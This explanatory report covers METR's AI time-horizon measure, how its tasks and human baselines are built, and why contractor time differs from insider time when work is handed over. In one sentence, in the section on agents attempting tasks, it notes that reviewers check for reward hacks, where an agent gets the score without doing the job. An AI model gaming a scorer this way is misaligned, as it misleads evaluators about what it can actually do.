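# Human time as a measure of long tasks: the delegation problem in AI time horizons

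## Measuring AI capability in human working hours

A time horizon measures AI capability in human working time. It is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, at which a model has a stated chance of success, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, written for METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR has published horizons for leading models ever since, and its chart showing that they rise exponentially with release date has drawn attention well outside the field. The *New York Times* compared the chart to Moore's law, and it helped spur the campaign for a slowdown in AI development, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

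Human time is an inconsistent measure of task length because it depends on who does the task. When METR timed people on fixes to its own software, one issue took a maintainer of the code 5 minutes and an outside contractor 81 minutes. Either time could serve as the length of that task. If every task in a test suite had the same gap, a model's time horizon would be about 16 times longer when calculated from the contractors' times than from the maintainers'.

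Three terms help keep the two clocks separate. An insider is someone who already works on the project, such as the maintainer of a code repository. A contractor is a skilled outsider, paid to attempt a task without earlier knowledge of the project. The contractor lacks context, which is information that an experienced insider uses but that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. For example, an insider might know that a certain test always fails on Mondays, or that a colleague tried the obvious fix last year and had to undo it. A contractor who is a better programmer than the insider can still lose an afternoon because they don't have this information.

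In his 2023 essay *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, published before METR's chart, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed comparing AI systems with people who have a fixed time for a task. A "one-month AGI" outperforms most knowledgeable humans given a month of working hours (about 167). Ngo argued that such a system would necessarily beat people at writing large software applications, founding startups and making new scientific discoveries. Kwa and colleagues credit Ngo, but METR fixes a success rate instead of a time and finds the task length at which a model achieves that rate. This gives every model a number, including early ones that could only do tasks that take people a few seconds.

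### How METR builds a time horizon

The work starts with a collection of tasks. The original suite had 170, from three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Human time | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps in a software developer's day |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Varied software tasks |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Machine-learning research engineering |

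One of the shortest tasks, at three seconds, is to pick which of four file names belongs to a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, after inferring the conversion rules from example files. An eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times as fast. METR wrote the very short tasks because models from before 2023 could do almost nothing longer. It designs its tasks to be self-contained, meaning a person or a model can do them with only the written instructions and supplied files. Software scores every result.

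METR then times people doing the tasks. It calls each timed attempt a baseline and the person making it a baseliner. The baseliners are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish as fast as they can. For the 2025 paper, they made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

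Only successful attempts count towards a task's length, a rule this report calls the success filter. It removes few attempts at the shortest tasks, where 236 of 249 succeeded, but nearly half of those on HCAST and RE-Bench, where 286 of 558 succeeded. METR takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, so successes of one hour and four hours make a two-hour task, where an ordinary average would give two and a half hours. The seven RE-Bench tasks instead have a fixed rating of eight hours, and the pass mark is the average score that people reached in runs of seven to nine hours. METR estimated the human time for 21 HCAST tasks that had no baselines.

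On its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelance contractor two hours. It adds that the figures probably overstate how long an expert would take, since professionals doing equivalent work in their own jobs have much more context.

AI agents then attempt the tasks. An agent here is a model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages the loop of action and response. In the original study, each agent attempted each task about eight times; METR now uses six runs. Each run counts as a success or a failure. Reviewers look for reward hacks, runs in which the agent got the score without doing the job, and rescore them where necessary.

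### The curve and a worked example

What remains is to turn a table of successes and failures into one number. METR fits this curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, and t is the human time for that task, which METR knows before the fit begins. For each model, the fit estimates the horizon h and the slope β (beta), a positive number that measures how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. The function σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1 and equals one half when x is zero. Since log h − log t is zero when t equals h, the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Nguyen and Fithian write the logarithms to base 2, so that one unit is one doubling of task length. A different base would rescale β without changing the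 curve.

Take a model with a horizon of 4 hours and a β of 0.6.

- On a 1-hour task, log₂ 4 − log₂ 1 = 2 − 0 = 2. Multiplied by 0.6 this is 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77. The model should succeed 77% of the time.
- On a 4-hour task the difference is 0, and σ(0) = 0.5.
- On a 16-hour task the difference is 2 − 4 = −2, which gives σ(−1.2), or about 23%.

So the model has a fair chance of completing a task four times as long as its horizon, and a fair chance of failing one a quarter as long. With a β of 1, it would succeed 12% of the time on the longer task and 88% on the shorter one. The gentler slope is more realistic. The model reaches 80% where σ(x) is 0.8, which happens when x is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings below 4 hours, or roughly 48 minutes. That is a fifth of the 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter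 than their 50% ones.

Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, and a model that solves one task in a family will often solve the rest. METR therefore weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. This gives a large family more influence than a small one, but less than it would have if all tasks were weighted equally.

The formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models by fitting a curve that could bend to follow the data. The curve was close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so longer tasks in that range were hardly harder. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a bigger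 problem for the older part of the chart than for the recent part, because GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes falls within the flat range, while the horizons of the leading 2026 models are well above it.

### Two misreadings

*MIT Technology Review* has observed that people often misinterpret the chart because its measures are complex, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR addresses two common mistakes on its own page.

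The hours in an AI's time horizon are human working hours, used to measure how hard a task is. They don't measure how long the AI runs. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they write code in one go where a person would revise it, and partly because they have less to look up. Running unattended all weekend does not by itself show that an agent has a weekend-long horizon. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems are still a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could split them. METR's idea of a long task is closer to debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they already tried.

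A model's horizon does not guarantee the same success rate on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the 50% success rate therefore reflects differences between tasks, and running the model again will not help with a task it always fails. The horizon also covers only the kinds of work in the test suite, mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

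### Where horizons stand

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found a doubling time of 207 days (about seven months), with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR calculates each model's horizon without using its release date, so the exponential trend comes from the data. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any one model's level, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon together.

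The pace then picked up. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, a figure METR's David Rein was asked to explain in the AXRP podcast interview *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally because the suite had few very long tasks and their human times were more often guesses. But in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) also conceded that a January forecast, with a median of 24 hours by the end of the year, already looked much too low. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its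 existing tasks.

It responded with a new suite of much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the results on 20 November 2026 and described the capabilities as also "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), drawing on reporting by *The Information*, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Cotra's 80th-percentile forecast for the end of the year was also about a working week.

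Shortening the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 raises the horizon's yearly growth from a little over threefold to tenfold. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* had already put growth at tenfold a year after the January update, compared with about threefold before 2024. Ngo's month of 167 hours is two doublings beyond a working week, and at the present rate the horizon would reach it in the middle of 2027. The central estimate in the 2025 paper was the middle of 2029.

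A growing share of the human times are estimated instead of measured. Researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks in the original suite, about one in eight. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks in the 228-task version relied on an expert's estimate because they had no valid timing. In the November suite, which contains the week-long tasks, the human times are mostly estimates.

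## Where the hours go when a job is handed to someone else

Handing a task to a contractor adds work that nobody would have to do if an insider kept the job. This hand-off overhead covers writing the brief, learning the project, asking and answering questions, and reviewing and reworking the result. The contractor spends some of these hours and the insider spends the rest, but a benchmark counts only the contractor's hours.

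Take an invented job that an insider could finish alone in 6 hours. The insider gives it to a contractor instead, and the hours go like this:

| Step | Who does it | Hours | Does a benchmark time it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the brief | Insider | 1.5 | No |
| Learning the project | Contractor | 8 | Yes |
| Doing the work | Contractor | 8 | Yes |
| Answering questions | Insider | 0.5 | No |
| Reviewing the result | Insider | 1 | No |
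| Reworking it | Contractor | 2 | Only before submission |

The job takes the insider 6 hours. It takes the contractor 18, or 21 if the insider's hours on the hand-off are included. Of the 15 added hours, 13 are spent on the hand-off. The other 2 arise because the contractor needs 8 hours for work that takes the insider 6.

The last three steps have almost no counterpart in a test task. Kwa and colleagues note that none of their tasks involves interacting with other people, so a baseliner has only the written instructions to work from. Software scores the work, and the success filter drops failed attempts, whereas a real client would send them back with comments.

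### What makes each part grow

The more an insider knows but has never written down, the longer the brief has to be. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a maintainer fixing a bug in a software package. The maintainer guesses the cause from earlier bugs, finds the right place quickly because they know the code, and chooses between a quick patch and a thorough repair based on the organization's priorities. A contractor can make up for not knowing the earlier bugs or the code by reading the code and trying things, which takes time. But they can't learn the organization's priorities from the code, so the insider has to explain them or the contractor has to guess.

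The person handing over a job can't write everything down in advance, because nobody knows which facts will matter. Von Hippel (1994), in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, defined the stickiness of information as the extra expense of getting it to a particular person in a form that person can use, so the same fact can be sticky for one contractor and not for another. Von Hippel quotes a scientist on why it is so hard to copy a gravity-wave detector. The critical detail might be how the builder glued the sensors, and the builder may forget to mention that the technician always weighs them down with a copy of *Physical Review*.

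Passing on know-how can be expensive even when everyone cooperates. Von Hippel cites a 1977 study by David Teece of 26 projects in which firms transferred technology abroad. Passing on the know-how accounted for 19% of total project costs on average, and ranged from 2% to 59%. These figures exclude the knowledge already contained in the blueprints, specifications and machines.

A more detailed brief can reduce the time a contractor spends learning. Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl (2008), in *Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs between Software Projects Offshored to India*, describe two ways a client can make up for what a supplier doesn't know. The client can teach the supplier the business, or write a specification so detailed that the supplier hardly needs to understand the business. In the invented job, the insider might spend 4 hours on the brief instead of 1.5 and so cut the contractor's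 learning from 8 hours to 3. Contractor time would fall from 18 hours to 13, although the job itself had not changed. The insider would have spent 5.5 hours in all to avoid 6 hours of work. A task's length in contractor time therefore depends partly on how much work its author put into the brief, which nobody times.

Learning takes up much of the time even on tasks that METR designed to need little context. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things like how to forward a network port. For the shortest tasks, METR timed its own staff and started the timer only after they had read the general instructions. Those times include almost no learning,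 so the times for the shortest and longest tasks don't measure quite the same thing.

In a real project, a newcomer's learning also uses up an insider's time. Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, called the man-month "a dangerous and deceptive myth" as a measure of a job's size. People and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a job without talking to each other, as they can when reaping wheat but not when writing an operating system. In Brooks's worked example, three people have four months for a job of 12 person-months, and the first month's work takes them two. Nine person-months remain, with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the next month training them. Only two people make progress that month, which leaves at least 7 person-months of work for five people in the last month. The project finishes as late as it would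 have if nobody had joined.

People have to ask more questions when each fact they need is easy to pass on but hard to identify. Von Hippel and Marcie Tyre followed 27 breakdowns of machines that assemble circuit boards. The machines' designers worked in a laboratory two or three hours' drive from the factory, and diagnosis moved between the two places about twice per problem, and in some cases seven times. Any one fact the designers turned out to need would have been easy to send, but sending everything would have meant describing the whole factory. The designers couldn't tell which facts to ask for until they had seen the machine fail and run tests on it.

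Dibbern and colleagues studied six software projects that a German financial firm had given to Indian suppliers, and held 27 interviews with people on both sides. The firm's own extra work fell under specification and design, knowledge transfer, control, and coordination, and it was heaviest on projects that needed a lot of knowledge specific to the firm. The firm's staff mostly had to make up for what the suppliers didn't know, not for bad faith. On one part of the replacement of the firm's current-account system, the supplier was supposed to do 60% of the work but did 30%, according to a manager at the firm. Nobody had recorded the staff's hours, so Dibbern and colleagues could only use the interviews to rate each project's extra costs as high, medium or low. These ratings are enough to rank the projects, but not to estimate how many hours any hand-off took.

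### When delegation saves time

Whether to delegate at all depends mainly on insider time. Let T be the time the insider would need to do the job alone, b the insider's time on the brief and on questions, r the time on review, and p the probability that the contractor's work is good enough. If it isn't, the insider does the job after all. Delegating then costs the insider b + r + (1 − p)T hours on average, and it saves time when that is less than T, which simplifies to

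b + r < pT

In the invented job, b is 2 hours, r is 1 and T is 6, so delegating saves time only if p is above one half. A contractor who succeeds 90% of the time saves the insider 2.4 hours on average, while one who succeeds 40% of the time adds 36 minutes to the insider's work. The formula overstates the time saved by assuming that the review catches every failure, and understates it by assuming that a failed attempt leaves nothing worth keeping.

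The contractor's pay does not appear in the formula, and including it can only make delegation less attractive. Suppose the contractor never fails. The insider saves 3 hours, and the contractor works 18, so the arrangement saves money only if the contractor costs less than a sixth as much per hour. At a 90% success rate the limit is about 13% of the insider's rate. At 50% there is nothing left to pay for the contractor's hours, and no wage is low enough, including zero. (An AI agent's running costs would enter the sum in the same place as the wage.)

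The essayist Gwern (2024) makes the same point without algebra in *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard*. He suggests that anyone who can't find a use for AI should ask whether they could give the job to a person who worked for free, since even free help isn't worth having if it saves no time on net.

Gwern's own example is a short essay on why cats bite people who are petting them, which took an hour or two to write. Chatbots in 2024 could not write a useful version from a one-sentence prompt, and fixing their drafts would have taken more time than the drafts saved. The chatbots had plenty of information about cats but lacked Gwern's file of clippings, prose style, formatting rules and sense of where on the website the piece belonged. Writing a brief that supplied all of this would have been more work than writing the essay.

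So a short task isn't necessarily easy to hand over. The research group Epoch AI made a similar point about email in a 2025 commentary on METR's chart. Most emails take well under an hour to write, but an assistant can't answer one about a possible job without knowing whether the recipient wants it, or follow up on a conversation it didn't hear. Explaining this to the assistant would take the recipient at least as long as writing the reply.

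Gwern's main argument is that none of this shows the helper is incapable. Gwern thought the 2024 models could probably have written the cat essay if they could have searched the clippings, learned from the earlier essays and edited the website directly. Setting that up is a large job, but it only has to be done once, and every later essay would need a much shorter brief. Some remote-assistant companies make new clients take a short course on using an assistant before assigning them one.

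### Why long jobs are harder to hand over

If the brief and the review grew in proportion to the job, and the success rate stayed the same, the job's length would not affect the inequality, because both sides would grow by the same factor. But the success rate is unlikely to stay the same, because a long job contains decisions that nobody foresaw when writing the brief. Brooks observed that the gaps and contradictions in an idea become clear only when people try to carry it out.

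Suppose that at each such decision the contractor has a 5% chance of making a choice that spoils the result, and that the decisions are independent. A 6-hour job with four decisions succeeds 81% of the time, and a 30-hour job with twenty succeeds 36% of the time. If the brief and review take 3 hours for the short job, it is worth delegating, because it saves an average of 4.9 hours of work (81% of 6). If they take 15 hours for the long job, it isn't, because it saves an average of only 10.8 (36% of 30), even though the contractor is equally good at both. Real decisions are neither independent nor equally serious, so the numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect. Brooks made the same point about schedules when he argued that if a project is a long chain of tasks, the chance that all of them go well becomes tiny.

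Asking more questions helps only up to a point, because each one takes some of the insider's time and the contractor has to notice that there is something to ask. A contractor who has never heard that the company plans to drop a product next year will not ask whether to bother supporting it. Von Hippel describes how this hurt software projects run by the traditional method. Analysts met the users at the start, agreed on written requirements and then worked apart from them, often for six months to two years. Too often the result was late, over budget and not what the customer wanted.

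Sometimes only the person who asked for a result can judge it. A British retail chain ordered a new frozen cake from a Danish bakery for a kind of social gathering that Danes don't hold, so the bakers couldn't tell when they had got it right. They sent prototypes for the chain's test kitchen to bake and taste, and reached a satisfactory cake after five rounds of revision over three months. Von Hippel takes the case from a study of 103 Danish food producers, over 40% of which had recently developed a product through exchanges like this.

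Learning doesn't necessarily take up a larger share of longer jobs. Some of it, such as installing the software and finding out how the project is organized, takes the same time however long the job is, so it takes up a larger share of short jobs. Kwa and colleagues suggest that new hires start to produce economic value after about a month. Spending that month on learning is reasonable for a one-year job but not for a one-day job.

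If a contractor needs a fixed amount of time to learn a project, the ratio of contractor time to insider time falls as jobs get longer. In the invented example, suppose the contractor always needs 8 hours to learn the project, and then 10 hours of work and rework for every 6 hours of insider time. The contractor would take nearly ten times as long as the insider on a 1-hour job, three times as long on the 6-hour job, and 1.8 times as long on a 60-hour job. METR's 5-minute fix, which took a contractor 81 minutes, is at the short end, where a fixed learning time would produce a very large ratio.

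But a 60-hour job may run through ten different parts of a project. If each part takes 8 hours to learn, the ratio stays at three. If the contractor also spends an hour on each pair of parts, working out how they affect each other, the ratio rises to 3.75, because ten parts form 45 pairs. Brooks gives the general formula for this: n parts that all need coordinating with each other form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of parts. Whether contractors fall further behind insiders on long jobs or catch up depends on which kind of learning takes the most time.

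### Long jobs that people do contract out

People hand over many long jobs without much trouble. Builders put up houses for clients who could not build them, and companies have bought research from outside laboratories for over a century. Von Hippel cites a review by David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg of all the projects that three large American research contractors carried out between 1900 and 1940. Most of the projects needed little knowledge specific to the client. Mowery and Rosenberg inferred that clients had kept projects needing more of that knowledge in their own laboratories, which is plausible, although they looked only at projects that clients had contracted out. *Explorations of the Impact of "Sticky" Local Information* (von Hippel, 1998), a later progress review, reports that the first empirical work had found a link between how sticky information is and where people solve the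 problems that need it.

A job that needs a lot of local knowledge can still be contracted out if the client divides it in the right place. Von Hippel contrasts two ways for a pair of firms to design an airplane. One firm could design the body and the other the engine, or one could design the front half of both and the other the back half. In the second case, nearly every decision about the front would force changes at the back. Splitting a long job into a great many tiny ones creates the same problem. Epoch AI points out that automating every one-second task would not automate the whole economy, because splitting work so finely makes each piece depend on context from the others.

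Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, put this trade-off into a model of a team of n specialists. Each member's net output is

y = B(H, n) − C(n)

where H is the general knowledge available, B is the benefit of specializing and C is the cost per member of coordinating the team. Both B and C rise with n. The team should grow until one more specialist would add as much to C as to B. Adam Smith had thought that the size of the market limits how far people divide up their work, and Becker and Murphy argue that coordination costs are more often the limit in modern economies. Their C is broader than the hand-off cost, since it also includes shirking and disputes over pay. One of their examples carries over directly, however. Historians who each studied only a few years would know those years better, but they would constantly need to consult whoever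 studied the years before and after. They can avoid most of this by specializing in longer periods that are more self-contained.

Custom computer chips used to be awkward to contract out, but a newer method made it easy. Under the old method, the customer explained what the chip should do, and the manufacturer designed it and made an expensive prototype. The prototype was typically wrong in some way, so they had to repeat the process. Under the newer method, manufacturers make standard chips covered in unconnected components and give customers a design program with the limits of the manufacturing process built in. The customer designs the connections, tests them in simulation and sends off a finished design, so neither side has to teach the other what it knows about its own work.

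Dividing up the work also changes the odds of success. The 30-hour job above was not worth delegating as a single piece with twenty decisions and one review at the end. As five 6-hour pieces, each with its own brief and review, it still takes 15 hours of the insider's time, but 81% of the pieces now succeed, and 15 hours is well below 24. This works only if the insider can judge each piece before the next one begins, as the retailer could with the cakes. The contractor also never works for more than a few days before an insider checks the result.

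The chipmakers' design program was expensive to write, but it was worth the expense because every customer needed the same knowledge of the manufacturing process. Von Hippel's general rule is that information needed n times justifies n times as much spending to make it easy to pass on. Having outsourced the same work before seems to help in a similar way. Of the six projects that Dibbern and colleagues studied, the one with the lowest extra costs was maintenance work that the firm had outsourced once before, to a domestic supplier.

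METR gives the same task instructions to several baseliners and every new model, so it can justify writing them far more carefully than an insider who has only one job to hand over. Baseliners therefore probably get better briefs than most contractors do.

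## Contractors and maintainers timed on the same software issues

The most direct measurement of the gap between insider time and contractor time comes from a small experiment in an appendix to the 2025 paper. Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues, which are written requests to fix or change something in a program, from one of METR's code repositories. METR's staff had dealt with all five in their ordinary work. One issue described two unrelated jobs, so Kwa and colleagues split it, bringing the total to six.

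The researchers recorded how long the repository's maintainers took, then gave issues to outside contractors and to three AI models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, and the newer version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Maintainers then scored the results by hand, as if reviewing a colleague's proposed change before merging it into the main code. A score of 1 meant they could merge the change as it stood, and 0.75 meant it had small flaws but was still fit to merge. A change that needed minor corrections first scored 0.25, and one that was wrong and needed fundamental rework scored 0.

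| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score | Slowdown | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 16× | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 5.7× | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, first job | 235 min | none | | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, second job | 5 min | 69 min | 1 | 14× | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 20 min | none | | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 19× | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

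The models' scores are averages over five or more runs. The contractor who did the second job in issue 9 worked on a slightly different version of it.

Kwa and colleagues report that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, a range people have often quoted since. The low end comes entirely from issue 8, where the contractor stopped after 113 minutes with a change that wasn't ready to merge. METR's success filter would normally discard such an attempt. The three contractor solutions that a maintainer could have merged took 14 to 19 times as long, and all three were for issues that took a maintainer about 5 minutes. There is no contractor time for the one issue that took a maintainer half a day.

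The five-minute figure also looks rounded. Kwa and colleagues say issue 11 took maintainers less than five minutes, and if it took 3 minutes, the slowdown was 31-fold.

### What slowed the contractors down

The paper reproduces two of the issues. Issue 1 is little more than an error message. One stage of a data pipeline fails to save a chart because the file or folder it needs doesn't exist. The file names show that the chart is one of the success curves METR fits to each model's results. The fix is probably a line that creates the missing folder. A maintainer can see this almost at once, but a newcomer first has to learn how the pipeline runs, which stage failed and how to rerun it to test the fix.

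Issue 8 consists of a short title and one sentence about how the "hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs". Bootstrapping estimates the uncertainty in a result by redrawing the data at random many times and repeating the calculation each time. METR's version redraws task families, then tasks, then runs. Since METR weights each task by the size of its family, the weights presumably need recalculating after each redraw, but the issue doesn't include the formula or where it belongs in the code. A maintainer who knew both spent 20 minutes on the issue.

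The contractors lacked some general technical knowledge as well as knowledge specific to METR. Kwa and colleagues report questions like "what is DVC?" and "what is bootstrapping again?" DVC is a publicly available tool that tracks data files and reruns the steps that depend on them. An outsider who had used DVC and remembered more statistics would have been quicker without knowing more about the project. So part of the slowdown comes from a poor match between the contractors' experience and the work. Better recruiting could reduce that part, but nobody has separated it from the rest.

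The maintainers' times may be too short for a different reason. Someone who reports a missing folder has often already worked out that the folder is missing, and the recorded 5 minutes may not include that thinking.

### Which human time predicted the models' scores

Kwa and colleagues found that contractor time predicted the three models' scores better than maintainer time did. This finding still matters, although the scores themselves are out of date. The models date from 2024, and on METR's main test suite their time horizons were about 9 minutes for GPT-4o, 29 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 39 for o1.

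The success curve from the first section allows a rough check. The table below applies it to the four issues with both contractor and maintainer times, using each model's horizon and the same illustrative slope of 0.6. A model's average review score stands in for its success rate.

| Model | Actual average score | Expected from maintainer times | Expected from contractor times |
|---|---|---|---|
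| GPT-4o | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| o1 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

Predictions based on maintainer times are much higher than the actual scores of all three models. Predictions based on contractor times are within about 0.1 of the actual score for each model, and would still be much more accurate with a steeper slope of 1. Contractor times also rank the issues correctly, since the models had their only real successes on the two issues with the shortest contractor times, 69 and 81 minutes, and failed on the two with the longest. With only four issues, this has a one-in-six chance of happening by luck.

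Neither the maintainers' time nor the contractor's time predicted well how models would do on issue 11. The issue asked for simple comments in ten Python files, and the maintainers found it the easiest. The models failed it in all of their roughly 30 runs. The best score was apparently 0.25, from one GPT-4o run. Based on the contractor's 93 minutes, about seven runs should have succeeded, so even contractor time made the issue look easier than it was for the models. Presumably the comments were easy only for someone who already knew what each file was for.

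The contractors and the models also struggled for different reasons. According to Kwa and colleagues, the models knew the tools and techniques that the contractors had to ask about, but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase. Saying that both are newcomers is therefore too simple an explanation of the match. If a contractor spends an hour working out DVC and a model fails because it misunderstands the codebase, the contractor's time may predict the model's failure in that repository but not in another.

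Kwa and colleagues suggested that time horizons may correspond better to the labor of a person with little context than to that of an insider. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* accepts this finding but argues that they should have concluded that their main results measure the wrong thing. Most software development needs a lot of context, so a forecast of which programming jobs AI will automate should compare AI with people who have it. This is a fair objection to using time horizons for such forecasts, but it doesn't make maintainer time a better predictor of what the models could do.

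### Does the gap shrink on longer jobs?

A fixed learning time would make the slowdown worst on short jobs, and the experiment has just enough data to draw a line through. The three 5-minute issues took contractors 81 minutes on average, and the 20-minute issue took 113. The extra 15 minutes of maintainer time therefore went with an extra 32 minutes of contractor time, or about 2.1 minutes for each one. Extending the line back to zero leaves about 70 minutes:

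contractor time ≈ 70 + 2.1 × maintainer time

On this line, the slowdown falls from 16-fold at 5 minutes to 3.3-fold at one hour and 2.3-fold at 8 hours. The 235-minute issue would have taken a contractor about nine and a half hours, more than the 8 hours METR usually paid its baseliners to spend on a task.

The line is only an illustration, because four points can't establish it. Three of them have the same maintainer time, so the slope depends entirely on the fourth, an attempt the contractor didn't finish. If the remaining corrections had taken another half hour, the slowdown at 8 hours would be 4.3-fold instead of 2.3-fold. Contractor times on the three 5-minute issues also differ by up to 24 minutes, nearly as much as the 32 minutes that set the slope.

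The four timings don't show that the relationship is a straight line. The same two points also fit a curve in which contractor time rises by a constant percentage each time maintainer time doubles. On that curve, contractors are faster than maintainers on jobs longer than about three and a quarter hours, which is absurd, but the timings don't rule it out.

A second check in the same paper gives some support to the idea that the gap shrinks on longer tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects, each labeled with an estimate of how long it would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues had contractors attempt six of these issues. The four labeled as fixes of under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 33, while METR converts that label to 3.9 minutes. The two labeled as one to four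 hours averaged 132 minutes, against a converted estimate of 120. The contractors therefore took about eight times the estimate on the short issues but only 1.1 times on the long ones.

These ratios compare measured times with estimates. The 3.9 minutes is just the middle of a wide category, and if the four short issues would have taken a prepared engineer 12 minutes each, the slowdown was under threefold. The benchmark's makers had also kept only well-specified issues, which are easier for an outsider. The line from METR's repository would have given 79 and 326 minutes for the two groups, about two and a half times what the contractors took. Any fixed learning time evidently varies a lot between projects.

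The LessWrong essay *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* applied the whole 5 to 18-fold range to the 50-minute horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and concluded that someone familiar with the code might do the same work in 3 to 10 minutes. A commenter objected that the range comes from using months of accumulated context on a job of a few minutes. The commenter thought prior context would save a factor of 2 to 4 at most on a month-long job, since a newcomer could learn what was needed and finish in two months, or perhaps six in a difficult field. The essay's author agreed that the gap should shrink on longer jobs and wanted more timings of people with high and low context.

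A second reason not to apply the range to a published horizon is that METR designed its test tasks to need little context, unlike the repository's issues. An insider would have less of an advantage on the test tasks, which belong to no project and so may not have insiders at all. Kwa and colleagues add that their baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which makes the measured task times shorter.

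The fixed time people spend reading a task's instructions might also help explain the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. A model gets through the instructions quickly, so two tasks could differ by ten minutes in human time but hardly at all in difficulty for a model. This is a guess, and testing it would require timings that separate the reading from the work.

### What a review costs

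Kwa and colleagues also timed the marking. Maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to review a run, and contractors took 8. The contractors' marks were also less consistent, with correlations of 50–60%, compared with 88–91% for the maintainers. If METR had used contractors for the marking, it would have saved the maintainers' time but got worse judgments.

Handing over a 5-minute issue is almost pointless under the rule that delegation has to save an insider more time than it takes. Even if the solution is always good, a 3.5-minute review leaves a saving of only 1.5 minutes, and writing a slightly fuller description of the issue could use that up. Because the contractor works for 81 minutes, they would have to charge less than a fiftieth of the maintainer's hourly rate for the maintainer to break even.

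A model may be cheap enough to run, but its success rate has to exceed 70% to make up for the time spent reviewing its work. If average scores are again treated as success rates, o1 exceeded 70% on two of the three 5-minute issues and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one. The true threshold is probably a little lower, because easy issues took less time than average to review.

The 235-minute issue is a much better candidate for delegation. If reviewing an attempt at it took 15 minutes, a model that succeeded one time in ten would still save the maintainer an average of 8.5 minutes per attempt, several times what a model that always succeeds saves on a 5-minute issue. The 2024 models made 15 attempts at the 235-minute issue in total, and all of them failed.

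### Later work with maintainers

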